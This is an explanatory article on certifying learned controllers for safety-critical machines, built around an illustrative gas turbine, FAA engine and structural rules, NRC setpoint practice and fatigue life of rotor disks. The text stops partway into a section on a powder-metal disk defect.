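# Safety envelopes and certified operating limits for learned control systems

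## What an operating limit is, and what a learned controller changes

An operating limit is a bound on a measurable quantity, such as speed, temperature, load or number of cycles, that an approved machine must not exceed in service. Jet engines, power-station turbines and many other machines whose failure can kill people run within such limits. Engineers derive the limits from the ways the parts fail, an authority approves them, and the machine's operator must stay within them. This system depends on the control software doing what its designers intended. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observes that conventional assurance techniques are based on the assumption that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Nobody can give that explanation for a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data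 or by trial and error rather than from rules written by engineers.

An imaginary gas turbine, with illustrative numbers, will serve as an example. It compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a bladed wheel, which turns the rotor. More fuel means hotter gas and a faster rotor. A neural network sets the fuel flow every 50 milliseconds. The certified maximum rotor speed is 105 percent of rated speed. An overspeed trip, independent of the network, cuts off the fuel when measured speed reaches a setpoint, which is below the limit to allow for measurement error and delay. A conventional backup controller can take over the fuel valve. The disk that carries the turbine blades is a life-limited part, which means that its failure would be hazardous and the operator must retire it after an approved number of cycles, even if it looks sound.

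### Limits on the present and limits on the past

The FAA's *Part 33 Airworthiness Standards* (2023), the US rules for aircraft engines, lists what needs a limit. The list for turbine engines has eighteen entries. It starts with rotor speed and gas temperature, continues with items such as oil pressure and fuel filtration, and later includes the number of start-stop stress cycles approved for each rotor disc.

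Speed and temperature limits apply to the turbine's present state. An instrument reading shows whether the turbine is within them, and if the gas is too hot, reducing fuel will cool it. The cycle limit applies to accumulated use. No gauge on the disk shows how much life remains, so somebody has to count the cycles, and no control action can undo one. Some limits restrict both present state and accumulated use. The FAA asks for a transient overspeed limit together with the number of times the overspeed may occur. Rated take-off power is also limited in duration. The FAA's *Ratings and Operating Limitations for Turbine Engines (Sections 33.7 and 33.8)* (2010) gives five minutes in normal use, which the agency may extend to ten for an aeroplane that loses an engine during take-off.

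The FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2022) requires a maximum number of flight cycles for parts like the disk, and a plan for withdrawing each part at its approved life, before a hazardous failure can happen. The plan has to show that loads, material properties and operating conditions are "sufficiently well known and predictable" for the limit to hold. This requirement matters for a learned controller because a network could keep speed and temperature below their limits at every instant and still wear the disk out early, by repeatedly raising and lowering the fuel flow and adding stress cycles that the life calculation didn't allow for.

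### Margin, envelope and approval

Margin is the distance between an operating limit and the point at which engineers expect damage or failure. For example, the rotor rule in Part 33 requires the manufacturer to establish, by test or analysis, that the rotor will not burst in five minutes at the most critical of several conditions. These include 120 percent of the maximum permissible speed and 105 percent of the highest speed that certain failures could produce. The result has to hold for the weakest rotor that the specification allows, so a better-than-average test rotor must run under harsher conditions to compensate. If the example turbine came under this rule, 120 percent of its 105 percent limit would be 126 percent of rated speed, so its margin before a burst would be at least 21 percentage points of rated speed.

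Engine makers also use "margin" for a gap below the limit. A new engine usually delivers its rated power while running somewhat below its limits, and the FAA circular on ratings calls this gap the performance margin. Wear reduces it, and an overhaul can restore it. "Margin" alone means the distance from the limit to failure.

All the operating limits together bound the safety envelope, the set of states and conditions in which operation is approved. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write such a set as a list of inequalities. Let *x* be the state of the machine, meaning its speeds, temperatures and so on. Each limit becomes a function φ of the state that must not go negative, and for the turbine's speed limit, with *N* as rotor speed in percent, that is

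φ(x) = 105 − N ≥ 0.

The states that satisfy every inequality form what they call the constraint set. Their example of why being in this set is not enough is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall yet, but it is certain to do so. A turbine can get into the same position. Suppose the rotor is at 104 percent and gaining 4 points a second (again illustrative). It will cross 105 percent in a quarter of a second, or five commands from the network. If the fuel valve and the hot gas already in the machine take longer than that to respond, no command can prevent the violation.

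Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a smaller safe set, inside the constraint set, with the property that a machine which starts in it stays in it:

x(t₀) in the safe set ⟹ x(t) in the safe set for all t ≥ t₀.

The safe set depends on both the machine and the controller. Two controllers on the same turbine, under the same 105 percent limit, can have different safe sets, and a controller that brakes late may have a very small one.

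The head of the FAA formally "establishes" an engine's limits, but according to the agency's circular, the manufacturer selects the ratings and their associated limits, then applies them in the certification tests. The tests may confirm the limits or show that some must be changed or added. The FAA approves what the manufacturer has demonstrated, and the two draw up a data sheet that becomes part of the engine's type certificate. The limits also go into the approved operating instructions that the owner receives with the engine, and the approved life of each life-limited part goes into the maintenance instructions. The operator must then run the engine within its limits and may never exceed them to reach rated power. Even a deteriorated engine must produce its rated power within those limits.

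### How a controller works, and how training makes one

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine, calculates a command, applies it, and measures again. If a rotor is below its target speed, the controller adds fuel. As the rotor speeds up and the gap shrinks, the controller adds less. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rule that turns measurements into commands. The rule might add fuel in proportion to the gap and limit how fast the fuel flow can rise, and an engineer can give a reason for each number in it.

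Certification under Part 33 already covers this machinery. The manufacturer must show that the control system keeps the engine within its approved limits as atmospheric conditions change. If a fault causes a switch from the primary system to the backup, the engine must not exceed any limit, surge or stall during the switch. The manufacturer must also develop the software by an FAA-approved method suited to how critical the function is. This last requirement is the main difficulty for a neural network.

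A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes nodes in layers, with a weight on each connection and a bias on each node. Here, sensor readings enter at the first layer and a fuel flow value leaves the last. Engineers choose the layout, and a learning algorithm finds the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters.

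A training algorithm can set the network's parameters in two ways. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the correct output. For the turbine, each example could pair a set of sensor readings with the fuel flow that a trusted but slow optimisation program would have chosen. The algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones, and the engineers then check the network on test data that was not used in training. In reinforcement learning, engineers don't supply correct outputs. The network runs a turbine, almost certainly a simulated one, and a formula scores the results, adding points for holding the target speed and subtracting them for excess temperature. The algorithm adjusts the parameters toward behaviour that scores higher over time. If the formula leaves out disk fatigue, training does not discourage behaviour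 that causes it.

Reinforcement learning suits control problems because the right fuel flow at one moment depends on its later effects. Official guidance has been slow to cover it. Agogino and colleagues exclude it and consider only supervised networks. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, added it to its draft guidance in June 2026.

Retraining changes a learned controller's parameters offline, and the new version is then installed. The parameters stay fixed between installations, so the network in operation is the one engineers tested. Online learning changes the parameters during operation, so the controller may differ from one hour to the next. The FAA roadmap calls the fixed kind "learned" AI and the changing kind "learning" AI. It avoids "offline" and "online" because readers may think of the Internet, and because machine-learning specialists sometimes use those terms for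 whether an algorithm takes its examples all at once or one after another. The FAA's position is that each new version of a fixed network goes through safety assurance before use. Nobody can qualify every version of a network that keeps changing, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the agency treats as a research topic.

### Why tracing requirements does not work on weights

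Agogino and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence that people can rely on a product. For conventional aviation software, much of that confidence comes from traceability. Engineers start with a requirement on the aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each item within the system, and finally write code to meet the lowest-level requirements. At every step they can explain why the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. Suppose, for illustration, that the backup controller contains a line that cuts fuel when the rotor passes 103 percent. An inspector can trace that line to a requirement on overspeed, and from there to the hazard of a burst disk. Any line that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect, because it may do something nobody asked for.

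When a trained network controls the turbine, the top-level requirement is still to keep the rotor at or below 105 percent. At the lowest level, though, are thousands of weights, none of which is solely responsible for preventing overspeed. Each weight affects the response to many different inputs, and its value was set by training to reduce error. The FAA roadmap says the links in the chain of requirements "are broken", since the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the trained network directly, or show that they cover the level above. In effect, the weights are the lowest-level requirements, and no engineer wrote them. Requirements can still be traced through the ordinary software around the weights, and an inspector can check that the code multiplies and adds exactly as the network's definition prescribes. This check shows that the turbine is running the intended network, but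 not whether that network controls the turbine well.

Agogino and colleagues state the objection more cautiously than the FAA does. They write that traceability cannot be readily established in the usual way for certain kinds of function, such as recognising a runway in a camera image. Even the top-level requirement for that function is hard to write, because nobody can define "looks like a runway" in pixels. A fuel controller is an easier case, because its inputs are a modest number of physical quantities and a requirement such as "never exceed 105 percent" is precise. The chain from that requirement down to the parameters is still missing, so the evidence has to come from the network's inputs and outputs and from the data and training behind it. The European agency, EASA (2026), takes much the same view. It told a conference of civil aviation directors that the flow-down of requirements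 may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA, also warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems.

Mathematical proof is an appealing replacement for the missing chain, but a proof certificate is different from certification. Certification is an authority's finding that a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. A proof certificate, such as the barrier certificates that Hobbs and colleagues mention, is a mathematical function whose properties prove that a controlled system stays in a set. Roughly, a barrier certificate is positive inside a region and zero on its edge, and the machine's equations of motion, with the controller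 in the loop, never let it fall below zero, so a machine that starts in the region cannot leave. The proof applies to the equations, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real turbine departs significantly from them, for example because a valve sticks or a sensor drifts. An authority may well accept a proof certificate as evidence, but it would still want to know who validated the model, so a turbine with a valid barrier certificate can still lack approval to run.

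### Three questions for the example turbine

The first question is whether the machine's limits are right. Materials data, burst tests and fatigue calculations answer this, and the network affects the answer through the loads it puts on the parts. The second is whether the controller keeps the machine within those limits. Tracing the code used to answer much of this, but a learned controller needs other evidence. The third is whether both answers still hold after retraining.

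Retraining affects the two answers differently. New weights do not change the speed at which the disk bursts, so the margin above 105 percent stands. They may change how often and how hard the fuel flow swings, though, so the fatigue load may differ from the one used to set the approved life. A new set of weights is also in principle a new controller, so tests showing that its predecessor stayed inside the limits do not automatically carry over. Run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor and a backup controller bound what an untrusted controller can do, would make this problem considerably easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers then need not repeat the safety verification each time the primary controller changes, but they add that some confidence in the primary controller itself is still necessary.

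## Turning a failure point into a certified limit

Engineers can estimate the speed at which a disk bursts or the load at which a wing breaks, but they can't know either exactly for any particular part. The approved limit is therefore lower than the estimate, by a margin that has to cover weaker-than-average material, errors in the calculation and the instruments, and the time a protective device needs to act. US rules for aircraft structures, aircraft engines and nuclear plants all provide for this margin, but they use quite different methods, not all of which carry over to a learned controller.

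### Aircraft structure: one factor for many unknowns

Structural engineers start from the limit load, which is the highest load they expect the structure to meet in service. They multiply it by a factor of safety to get the ultimate load. Both definitions appear in the eCFR's *§ 29.301 Loads*, a helicopter rule in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations. For large aeroplanes, section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise:

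ultimate load = 1.5 × limit load.

An older version of the US small-aeroplane rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.303 Factor of safety* (2008) and the section after it, requires the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failure. If a wing fitting has a limit load of 100 kilonewtons (an illustrative number), it may flex at that load but must spring back. At its ultimate load of 150 kilonewtons, it may stay bent, provided it holds for three seconds. The rule adds no factor against permanent bending, so the 1.5 is a margin against breaking only. SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, gives the same three seconds for large aeroplanes in Europe, except in dynamic tests that simulate the actual loading.

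For manoeuvres, engineers express the limit load as a load factor *n*, the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, which is 1 in steady level flight and rises in a hard pull-up. A regulator can prescribe its value. The eCFR's *§ 29.337 Limit maneuvering load factor* prescribes a range from 3.5 to −1.0 for helicopters, but allows a manufacturer to choose a smaller range, which must at least span 2.0 to −0.5, if analysis and flight tests show that the chance of exceeding it is extremely remote.

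The load a wing can generate also depends on airspeed, so engineers draw a V-n diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. Its left-hand boundary is a curve. Lift at a given wing angle grows with the square of airspeed, and at the stall speed *V*ₛ the wing can only just support the aircraft, so the greatest load factor it can reach at speed *V* is

n = (V / Vₛ)².

For an aeroplane that stalls at 100 knots and has a limit load factor of 2.5 (both illustrative), the curve reaches 2.5 at 100 × √2.5, or about 158 knots. Below that speed, the wing stalls before the load reaches the limit. Above it, a hard enough pull on the controls could exceed the limit, so the boundary becomes a flat line at 2.5. A vertical line at the design dive speed closes the diagram on the right, and a similar shape below zero covers downward loads. The rule on load factors (Federal Aviation Administration,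 2012) makes an exception for the curved part, where the wing's maximum lift keeps the aircraft from reaching the prescribed value.

Section 25.333, which precedes *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* (2012) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the aeroplane to meet the strength requirements at every combination on and within the boundary of a diagram of speed and load factor. The manufacturer must also use this diagram to determine the aeroplane's structural operating limitations, so designers work from the same drawing that later supplies the pilot's limits.

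The Federal Aviation Administration (2024) requires a gap of at least 0.07 Mach between design cruise speed and design dive speed at altitudes where the effects of approaching the speed of sound limit cruise speed. A manufacturer may reduce this gap with an analysis that includes the effects of automatic systems, but never below 0.05 Mach. This is a small but useful precedent for learned controllers because it allows analysis of a control system to justify a smaller margin while keeping a fixed minimum.

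The factor of 1.5 is much blunter. Section 25.303 does not divide it into shares for material scatter, model error or anything else, although engineers usually take it to cover some of each. Manufacturers must also validate their load calculations with flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. For a small aeroplane with a pressurised cabin, the eCFR lists 1.33 times the maximum relief pressure as one of the design loads. The factor of 1.5 applies on top of that, so the cabin has to hold nearly twice the maximum relief pressure. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Structure* still included section 25.303 in July 2026, next to a section on the interaction of systems and structures.

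### Engines: ratings, redlines and 150 hours of running

Speed, temperature and time together damage an engine's parts, so its limits are set in combination rather than by multiplying a single load. Under section 33.7 of the Federal Aviation Administration's engine rules, *14 CFR Part 33*, a turbine rating combines a power or thrust with a rotor speed, a gas temperature and a time. Pilots call the upper limits redlines, after the marks on the gauges. The manufacturer must set each rated power at what the weakest engine of the type can be expected to produce.

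The manufacturer must also account for the accuracy of the control system and instruments when setting the limits. Suppose the temperature system can read 5 °C low. When the gauge reads 900 °C, the gas may then be at 905 °C. The manufacturer could keep the redline at 900 °C and show that the engine tolerates 905 °C, or lower the redline to 895 °C.

Speed and temperature often overshoot briefly when an engine accelerates. Besides the transient overspeed limit, section 33.7 provides for transient limits on gas temperature and torque, and the manufacturer must demonstrate all of them in the endurance test. If the approval is for 20 overshoots, then 20 of the accelerations in the test must reach the transient limit. If the manufacturer wants no cap on the number, half of all the required accelerations must reach it.

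The endurance test lasts at least 150 hours. For most aeroplane engines it is a six-hour sequence that the manufacturer runs 25 times. One sequence consists of:

- an hour that alternates every five minutes between take-off power and idle
- half an hour at maximum continuous power, or at take-off power in ten of the 25 sequences
- an hour and a half at maximum continuous power
- two and a half hours at 15 or more speeds between idle and maximum continuous
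- half an hour with six fast accelerations from idle to take-off power

This adds up to nearly 19 hours at take-off power, which a pilot may normally use for only five minutes at a time. With a few exceptions, speed, power and gas temperature must be at least 100 percent of the value for the rating under test. Afterwards mechanics take the engine completely apart, and every part must be fit for further service.

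This shows that an engine survives at its limits but gives little idea of how far beyond them it would fail, so other requirements supply the margin. One is the rotor burst rule. Its 120 percent requirement drops to 115 percent for emergency ratings of less than two and a half minutes, which a pilot uses only after another engine has failed. For temperature, the engine must run for five minutes at maximum permissible speed with the gas at least 42 °C above the steady limit, and the turbine must still be within serviceable limits afterwards.

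A manufacturer may calculate a rotor's burst speed instead of testing for it, provided the calculation tool has already predicted the results of overspeed tests on a similar rotor and the manufacturer has validated the tool for each material. The new rotor must also stay within the range of shapes, stresses and temperatures of the rotors used for validation, so the manufacturer may not extrapolate. A similar restriction would make sense for a neural network, whose behaviour outside the range of its data is even harder to predict than a rotor's.

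The endurance test also requires any automatic control that is part of the engine to control the engine during the test, except where a pilot would normally override it. If this rule applied to the example turbine, the network would run the fuel valve for those 150 hours. Any wear found on the parts afterwards would be evidence about the turbine with that particular network.

### Nuclear plants: a chain of separate limits

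Nuclear rules divide the range between normal operation and failure into named steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every US nuclear plant it licenses to have technical specifications, a set of operating rules attached to the licence. The eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* defines their main parts.

A nuclear reactor's safety limit is a bound on an important process variable that protects the physical barriers around the radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees.

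A limiting safety system setting is the value at which an automatic protective device acts. The operator must choose it so that the device corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds the safety limit. It corresponds to the setpoint in the turbine example.

A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. A plant with a broken emergency pump may be well within every safety limit and still have to shut down or follow an approved remedy, because the accident analysis assumes that the pump will work. Process variables whose values are starting points for the accident analysis also need such a condition. Surveillance requirements oblige the operator to test, calibrate and inspect so that these assumptions remain true.

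All of these numbers come from the plant's safety analysis. In the NRC's example, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that value becomes the limit in the technical specifications. The applicant must also submit a summary of the reasons for each specification, so a later reviewer can see which assumption each limit protects.

In the turbine example, 105 percent would correspond to the safety limit, and the trip setpoint to the safety system setting. The limiting conditions would include working speed sensors and a fuel shut-off valve that closes in time. For a learned controller, it would be sensible to also require that the installed weights be the version assumed in the safety analysis.

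The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) gives guidance on the setpoint itself and endorses an industry standard that ISA, the International Society of Automation, reaffirmed in 2025. The guide also uses an analytical limit, which is the value the safety analysis uses for the start of protective action. The gap between this limit and the setpoint must cover instrument errors. Under the standard, the bound for each random, independent error should cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. With fewer measurements, the bound must be wider to keep the same confidence. When there are too few measurements for statistical analysis, the engineer must choose a bounding value and document the basis for it.

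The standard treats larger error estimates as conservative when calculating the setpoint, because they move it further from the limit, but smaller ones as conservative when checking calibration. Technicians use the calibration check to decide whether an instrument has drifted abnormally since its last calibration, and a larger error estimate widens the band of acceptable readings, which can hide a failing instrument.

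The regulatory framework around this chain is changing. Campbell (2026) reports in *Navigating Nuclear* that on 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a new set of rules that commercial reactors can voluntarily use as an alternative route to licensing. The eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* keeps operating limits, limiting conditions and surveillance, but drops the terms "safety limit" and "limiting safety system setting". In July the NRC proposed a much wider rewrite, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Its summary of major provisions includes a new rule on the credibility of modelling and simulation and does not mention § 50.36. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and expects the Commission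 to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### What each margin covers

| Source of uncertainty | Aircraft structure | Aircraft engine | Nuclear setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter in material | Part of the 1.5 | Result must hold for the weakest rotor within specification | Left to the analysis behind the safety limit |
| Model error | Part of the 1.5, plus flight measurements of loads | Burst calculation must match earlier tests on similar rotors | Analysis must bound the real plant and its equipment |
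| Measurement error | No separate allowance | Limits account for control and instrument accuracy | Statistical or bounding allowance for each error |
| Delay | No separate allowance | Included in the peak speed after a failure, plus 5 percent | Device must act early enough to stay inside the safety limit |

An itemised margin is easier to update than a lump factor. If the turbine gets a slower fuel valve, an engineer can calculate how far to move the setpoint, but nobody can say how much of a factor of 1.5 the slower valve has used up. But an itemised margin covers only the errors somebody thought to list, while a lump factor leaves some room for the rest. The example turbine has a lump margin between its 105 percent limit and the 126 percent that the rotor must survive, and an itemised allowance below 105 percent.

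### The trip setpoint of the example turbine

The numbers here are illustrative, and all are in percent of rated speed. Three errors could make the measured speed lower than the true one: 0.4 from the sensor, 0.3 from the electronics and 0.2 from drift since the last calibration. Simple addition gives 0.9, which is right only if all three are at their worst in the same direction at the same moment. Independent errors rarely line up like that. Their variances add, and variance is the square of the spread, so engineers combine the errors by the root of the sum of squares:

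√(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.29 ≈ 0.54.

Then there is the delay. The rotor keeps accelerating between the moment the measured speed reaches the setpoint and the moment the fuel cut takes effect. If the speed can rise by 8 percent per second and the response takes 0.15 seconds, the rotor gains another 8 × 0.15 = 1.2. The highest acceptable setpoint is

105 − 0.54 − 1.2 = 103.26,

or about 103.2 percent after rounding down.

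The 1.2 stays outside the square root because a delay always pushes the speed in the same direction. If an engineer put it under the root with the errors, the total allowance would shrink to 1.32 and the setpoint would rise to 103.68. With the errors at their bounds, the rotor could then reach 105.42 percent before the fuel cut took effect.

Root-sum-square also fails when errors share a cause. For two errors *a* and *b* with correlation ρ, the combined error is

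√(a² + b² + 2ρab).

With ρ = 0 this is the root of the sum of squares, and with ρ = 1 it is plain addition. Suppose the sensor and the electronics are in the same hot enclosure, and heat makes both read low. Their errors then add to 0.7, the total with drift becomes √(0.7² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.73, and the setpoint must drop to about 103.0. If all three errors share a cause, the total is 0.9 and the setpoint is 102.9. The NRC guide likewise allows engineers to add dependent errors algebraically.

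Engineers do not always agree on whether errors are independent, and the guide describes a long-running discussion between NRC staff and others about drift. A manufacturer might specify a drift of 0.25 percent per six months for an instrument that goes 24 months between calibrations. If the instrument keeps drifting the same way, the four periods add to 1 percent. If each period's drift is independent of the last, they combine to 0.5 percent. If the turbine's 0.2 is a six-month figure and its calibration interval is two years, its drift is 0.8 under the first assumption and 0.4 under the second, a difference that moves the setpoint by about 0.3 points. Calibration records could show which assumption fits a given instrument. Without them, straight addition is the safer assumption for the setpoint.

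The instruments may also read high, so a trip set at 103.2 percent could act when the true speed is only about 102.7 percent and shut down a healthy turbine. To avoid this, the network has to keep the rotor below about 102.7 percent, even during overshoots, which is more than two points below the certified limit.

### Why a neural network has no factor of 1.5

A factor of safety works because, leaving fatigue aside, a fitting that holds at 150 kilonewtons will also hold at 100, so one severe test covers the milder cases. Similarly, a wing that is strong enough at the corners of its V-n diagram is probably strong enough in the middle. The inputs to a neural network have no such order. A network that sets the right fuel flow at 104 percent speed on a hot day may set the wrong one at 98 percent on a mild day. Training reduces the error over the examples as a whole but does not guarantee a small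 error at each point between them, so good results at the corners of a network's operating envelope would be little evidence of good results in the middle.

It is also unclear which quantity the factor of 1.5 should multiply. Scaling the inputs by 1.5 would turn a speed of 100 percent into 150 percent, well past the speed the rotor has to survive, and the network's output there would be meaningless. Dividing the fuel command by 1.5 would help prevent overspeed but could put out the flame at low power, because whether less fuel is safer depends on the situation. Multiplying the largest error seen in testing by 1.5 would give a bound only if untested inputs could not be much worse than tested ones, which the engineers would still need to show.

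Material properties vary from part to part, so one weak disk is usually a problem for one engine. But every copy of a network has the same weights and makes the same mistake on the same input, which is close to the worst form of the shared-cause problem. Running a second copy alongside the first can reveal a hardware fault, but if the network computes the wrong fuel flow, both copies will produce the same wrong value.

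For conventional software, the engine rules rely on an approved development method rather than a safety factor. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety analysis rule requires hazardous engine effects to be extremely remote, with a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but states that "absolute proof is not possible" at such low rates. If the failure rate of a single part can't be sensibly estimated, the manufacturer may rely on the rules for materials, rotor overspeed and life-limited parts instead. None of these alternatives covers software, so they can't be used for a neural network whose failure rate can't be estimated.

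Conventional control engineering has a partial equivalent in the gain margin, the factor by which a controller's response could strengthen before the machine started to oscillate out of control. Engineers can calculate a gain margin for a neural network by treating it as a simple controller around a single operating point. The result applies only near that point, so a network whose response varies across its range would need many such calculations.

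The remaining step is to put the margin on the physical quantities. The gaps from 103.2 to 105 and from 105 to 126 protect the turbine whatever made the rotor speed up, so the setpoint calculation has no term for the network's error. The network can still affect the calculation through the rate of 8 percent per second. If that is the fastest rise the hardware allows, with the fuel valve wide open and the load suddenly gone, no set of weights can make the rotor speed up faster. If engineers took the rate from records of an earlier controller, a new network that opens the valve faster could make it wrong. At 12 percent per second, the rotor would gain 1.8 points during the response time, and the setpoint would have to drop to about 102.6.

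## Setting and policing the life of parts that fatigue

The margin between the example turbine's 105 percent limit and the 126 percent that its rotor must survive exists only while the disk is sound. A disk with a large enough crack can burst at normal running speed, and an overspeed trip cannot prevent this. Engineers therefore retire each disk before even a small crack should form, on a schedule that depends on assumptions about the metal, the workshop and the way people run the turbine. A learned controller adds another assumption, because it affects how much each run stresses the disk.

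### Low-cycle fatigue

When the turbine starts, the spinning disk has to keep its rim and blades from flying outward. The hot gas also heats the rim sooner than the thick centre, and the uneven expansion adds stress. Shutdown removes both loads. Stress is highest at the edges of holes, in the central bore and in the slots that hold the blades. The metal there may stretch permanently by a tiny amount in each cycle, and after enough cycles it cracks.

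Engineers call this low-cycle fatigue because it takes relatively few cycles, typically fewer than 100,000 according to the FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (Advisory Circular 33.70-1, 2009). Vibration, by contrast, can put millions of much smaller cycles on a part within hours. The circular treats a crack as having formed once it is about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep (0.76 by 0.38 millimetres). Under this approach, called safe life, a rotating part's useful life ends at that point, even though the crack may need thousands more cycles to break the disk.

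### From flight profile to approved life

The circular describes one acceptable way to calculate the cycle limit that section 33.70 of the FAA's engine rules requires. The manufacturer must first get FAA approval for its whole lifing method, and must get approval again for any later change.

The calculation starts with a flight profile, which is the power required at each moment from start to shutdown. For an aeroplane, it covers taxi, take-off, climb, cruise, approach, landing and reverse thrust. The manufacturer can set every variable to its most damaging value, in which case the profile needs little validation. A more realistic profile usually gives a longer life, but the manufacturer needs more evidence that operators fly that way.

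Engineers use the profile to work out the rotor speeds, pressures and temperatures inside the engine for each part of the flight. They allow for control tolerances, differences between engines, wear between overhauls, and hot and cold starts. They then calculate how cooling air moves through the cavities around the disk and how hot each part of the disk becomes. They need the temperatures during power changes as well as at steady power, because the worst stress can occur while the rim is already hot and the centre is still cold. They have to confirm these temperatures with measurements on development engines.

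A computer model then gives the stress and strain at every likely crack site throughout the flight. Engineers convert these into a number of cycles using fatigue tests on samples of production-grade metal made by production methods. Samples that look identical can crack at very different ages, so the number has to be safe for a very weak part, not just an average one. No more than 1 part in 1,000 may have a crack by the end of the life. The circular also allows 1 in 740, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than three standard deviations (three sigma) below the average.

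Suppose, for illustration, that half of all the example turbine's disks would crack before 60,000 cycles, and that the natural logarithm of the life follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.366. The life at minus three sigma is

60,000 × e^(−3 × 0.366) ≈ 20,000 cycles.

A typical disk therefore retires with two-thirds of its life unused, because nobody can tell in advance which disk is the weak one.

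A manufacturer can also cycle a complete disk in a test rig. One disk is a very small sample, so the manufacturer has to reduce the measured life to allow for scatter and for differences between the rig and the engine. If the disk bursts during the test, engineers can work backwards from the fracture surface to estimate when the crack reached 0.030 inches, or they can use the cycle count at the last inspection that found no crack.

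The FAA may approve a shorter life than the manufacturer calculated. After reviewing the method and the manufacturer's experience, it assigns a safety factor. A factor of 1.0 leaves the life unchanged, and other factors reduce it, sometimes substantially. Even a part that would outlast the aircraft gets an approved life, so that someone records its use. The rest of this section assumes the FAA approved the full 20,000 cycles for the example disk.

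### Flaws that the calculation assumes away

Historically, this method assumed that the disk had no defects. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007), which introduced section 33.70, cites two fatal accidents caused by disks that did have defects. In July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 people, because of a flaw that had formed in an engine disk's titanium when the metal was molten. In 1996, a disk on an MD-88 failed at Pensacola, Florida, because a fatigue crack had started in a patch of abnormal metal that dated from manufacture.

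From 1984 to 1989, material, manufacturing and maintenance flaws caused about three uncontained engine failures a year, or 1.2 per 10 million flights. In an uncontained failure, fragments escape through the engine casing. The FAA attributed about 40 percent of recent rotor cracks and failures to manufacturing flaws.

After the Sioux City crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, recommended that engine makers evaluate damage tolerance, which means assuming that a part has a flaw and calculating how long the flaw would take to break it. A requirement to do so took effect in 2007, eighteen years after the crash.

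The full version is probabilistic. Engineers estimate how many flaws of each size a given amount of metal contains, and normally treat each flaw as a sharp crack from the first cycle. They calculate how the crack grows and how likely an inspection is to find it in time. The chance of detection depends on the surface, the equipment and the inspector's attention span. Engineers then compare the resulting failure probability with a target. The circular treats this probability as a relative figure, useful for comparing designs, because engineers can't quantify every variable well enough to predict the actual number of failures.

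For some kinds of surface damage, the data for such an analysis do not exist yet. In the interim, the circular requires that a crack of 0.030 by 0.015 inches take at least 3,000 flight cycles, or half the certified life if that is less, to grow to failure. Engineers must assume the crack is at the worst location and angle. For the example disk, half the life is 10,000 cycles, so the 3,000-cycle minimum applies. A part with a certified life of 4,000 cycles would need only 2,000.

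The FAA does not allow an operator to use those 3,000 cycles to run the disk to 23,000, or to keep it in service even longer with regular inspections. It also forbids returning a cracked rotor to service. The 3,000 cycles are a reserve for a disk with a scratch or flaw that nobody has noticed, and such a disk would have no margin left if operators used the reserve up on ordinary ageing. A damage tolerance analysis can shorten the approved life if the risk from flaws is too high, but it can't lengthen it. The rule is looser for pressure casings and similar static parts. Their approved life may include some crack growth if tests support the growth calculation, a safe margin to failure remains, and inspections are mandatory wherever the life depends on finding cracks.

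Section 33.70 also requires three linked plans for each part. The engineering plan contains the life calculation and its assumptions. The manufacturing plan fixes the steps that give the metal the properties assumed in that calculation. For example, if an air hole near the rim reaches its required life only with cold expansion after drilling, the plan may have to specify that step. The service management plan limits repairs and provides for monitoring how operators use the engine, which the circular says may change when the engine changes owner. The circular describes the plans as a closed loop, in which findings from service go back to the engineers who made the assumptions.

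### The powder-metal defect

Pratt & Whitney makes some of its disks from powdered metal, and a contaminant in the powder can act as a built-in flaw. AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections* traces the discovery of this problem to a V2500 engine in March 2020. In July 2023, the company disclosed that disks made between late 2015 and 2021 were affected. By then, a compressor rotor had also failed on a newer engine, the PW1100G, and the crew had aborted the take-off.

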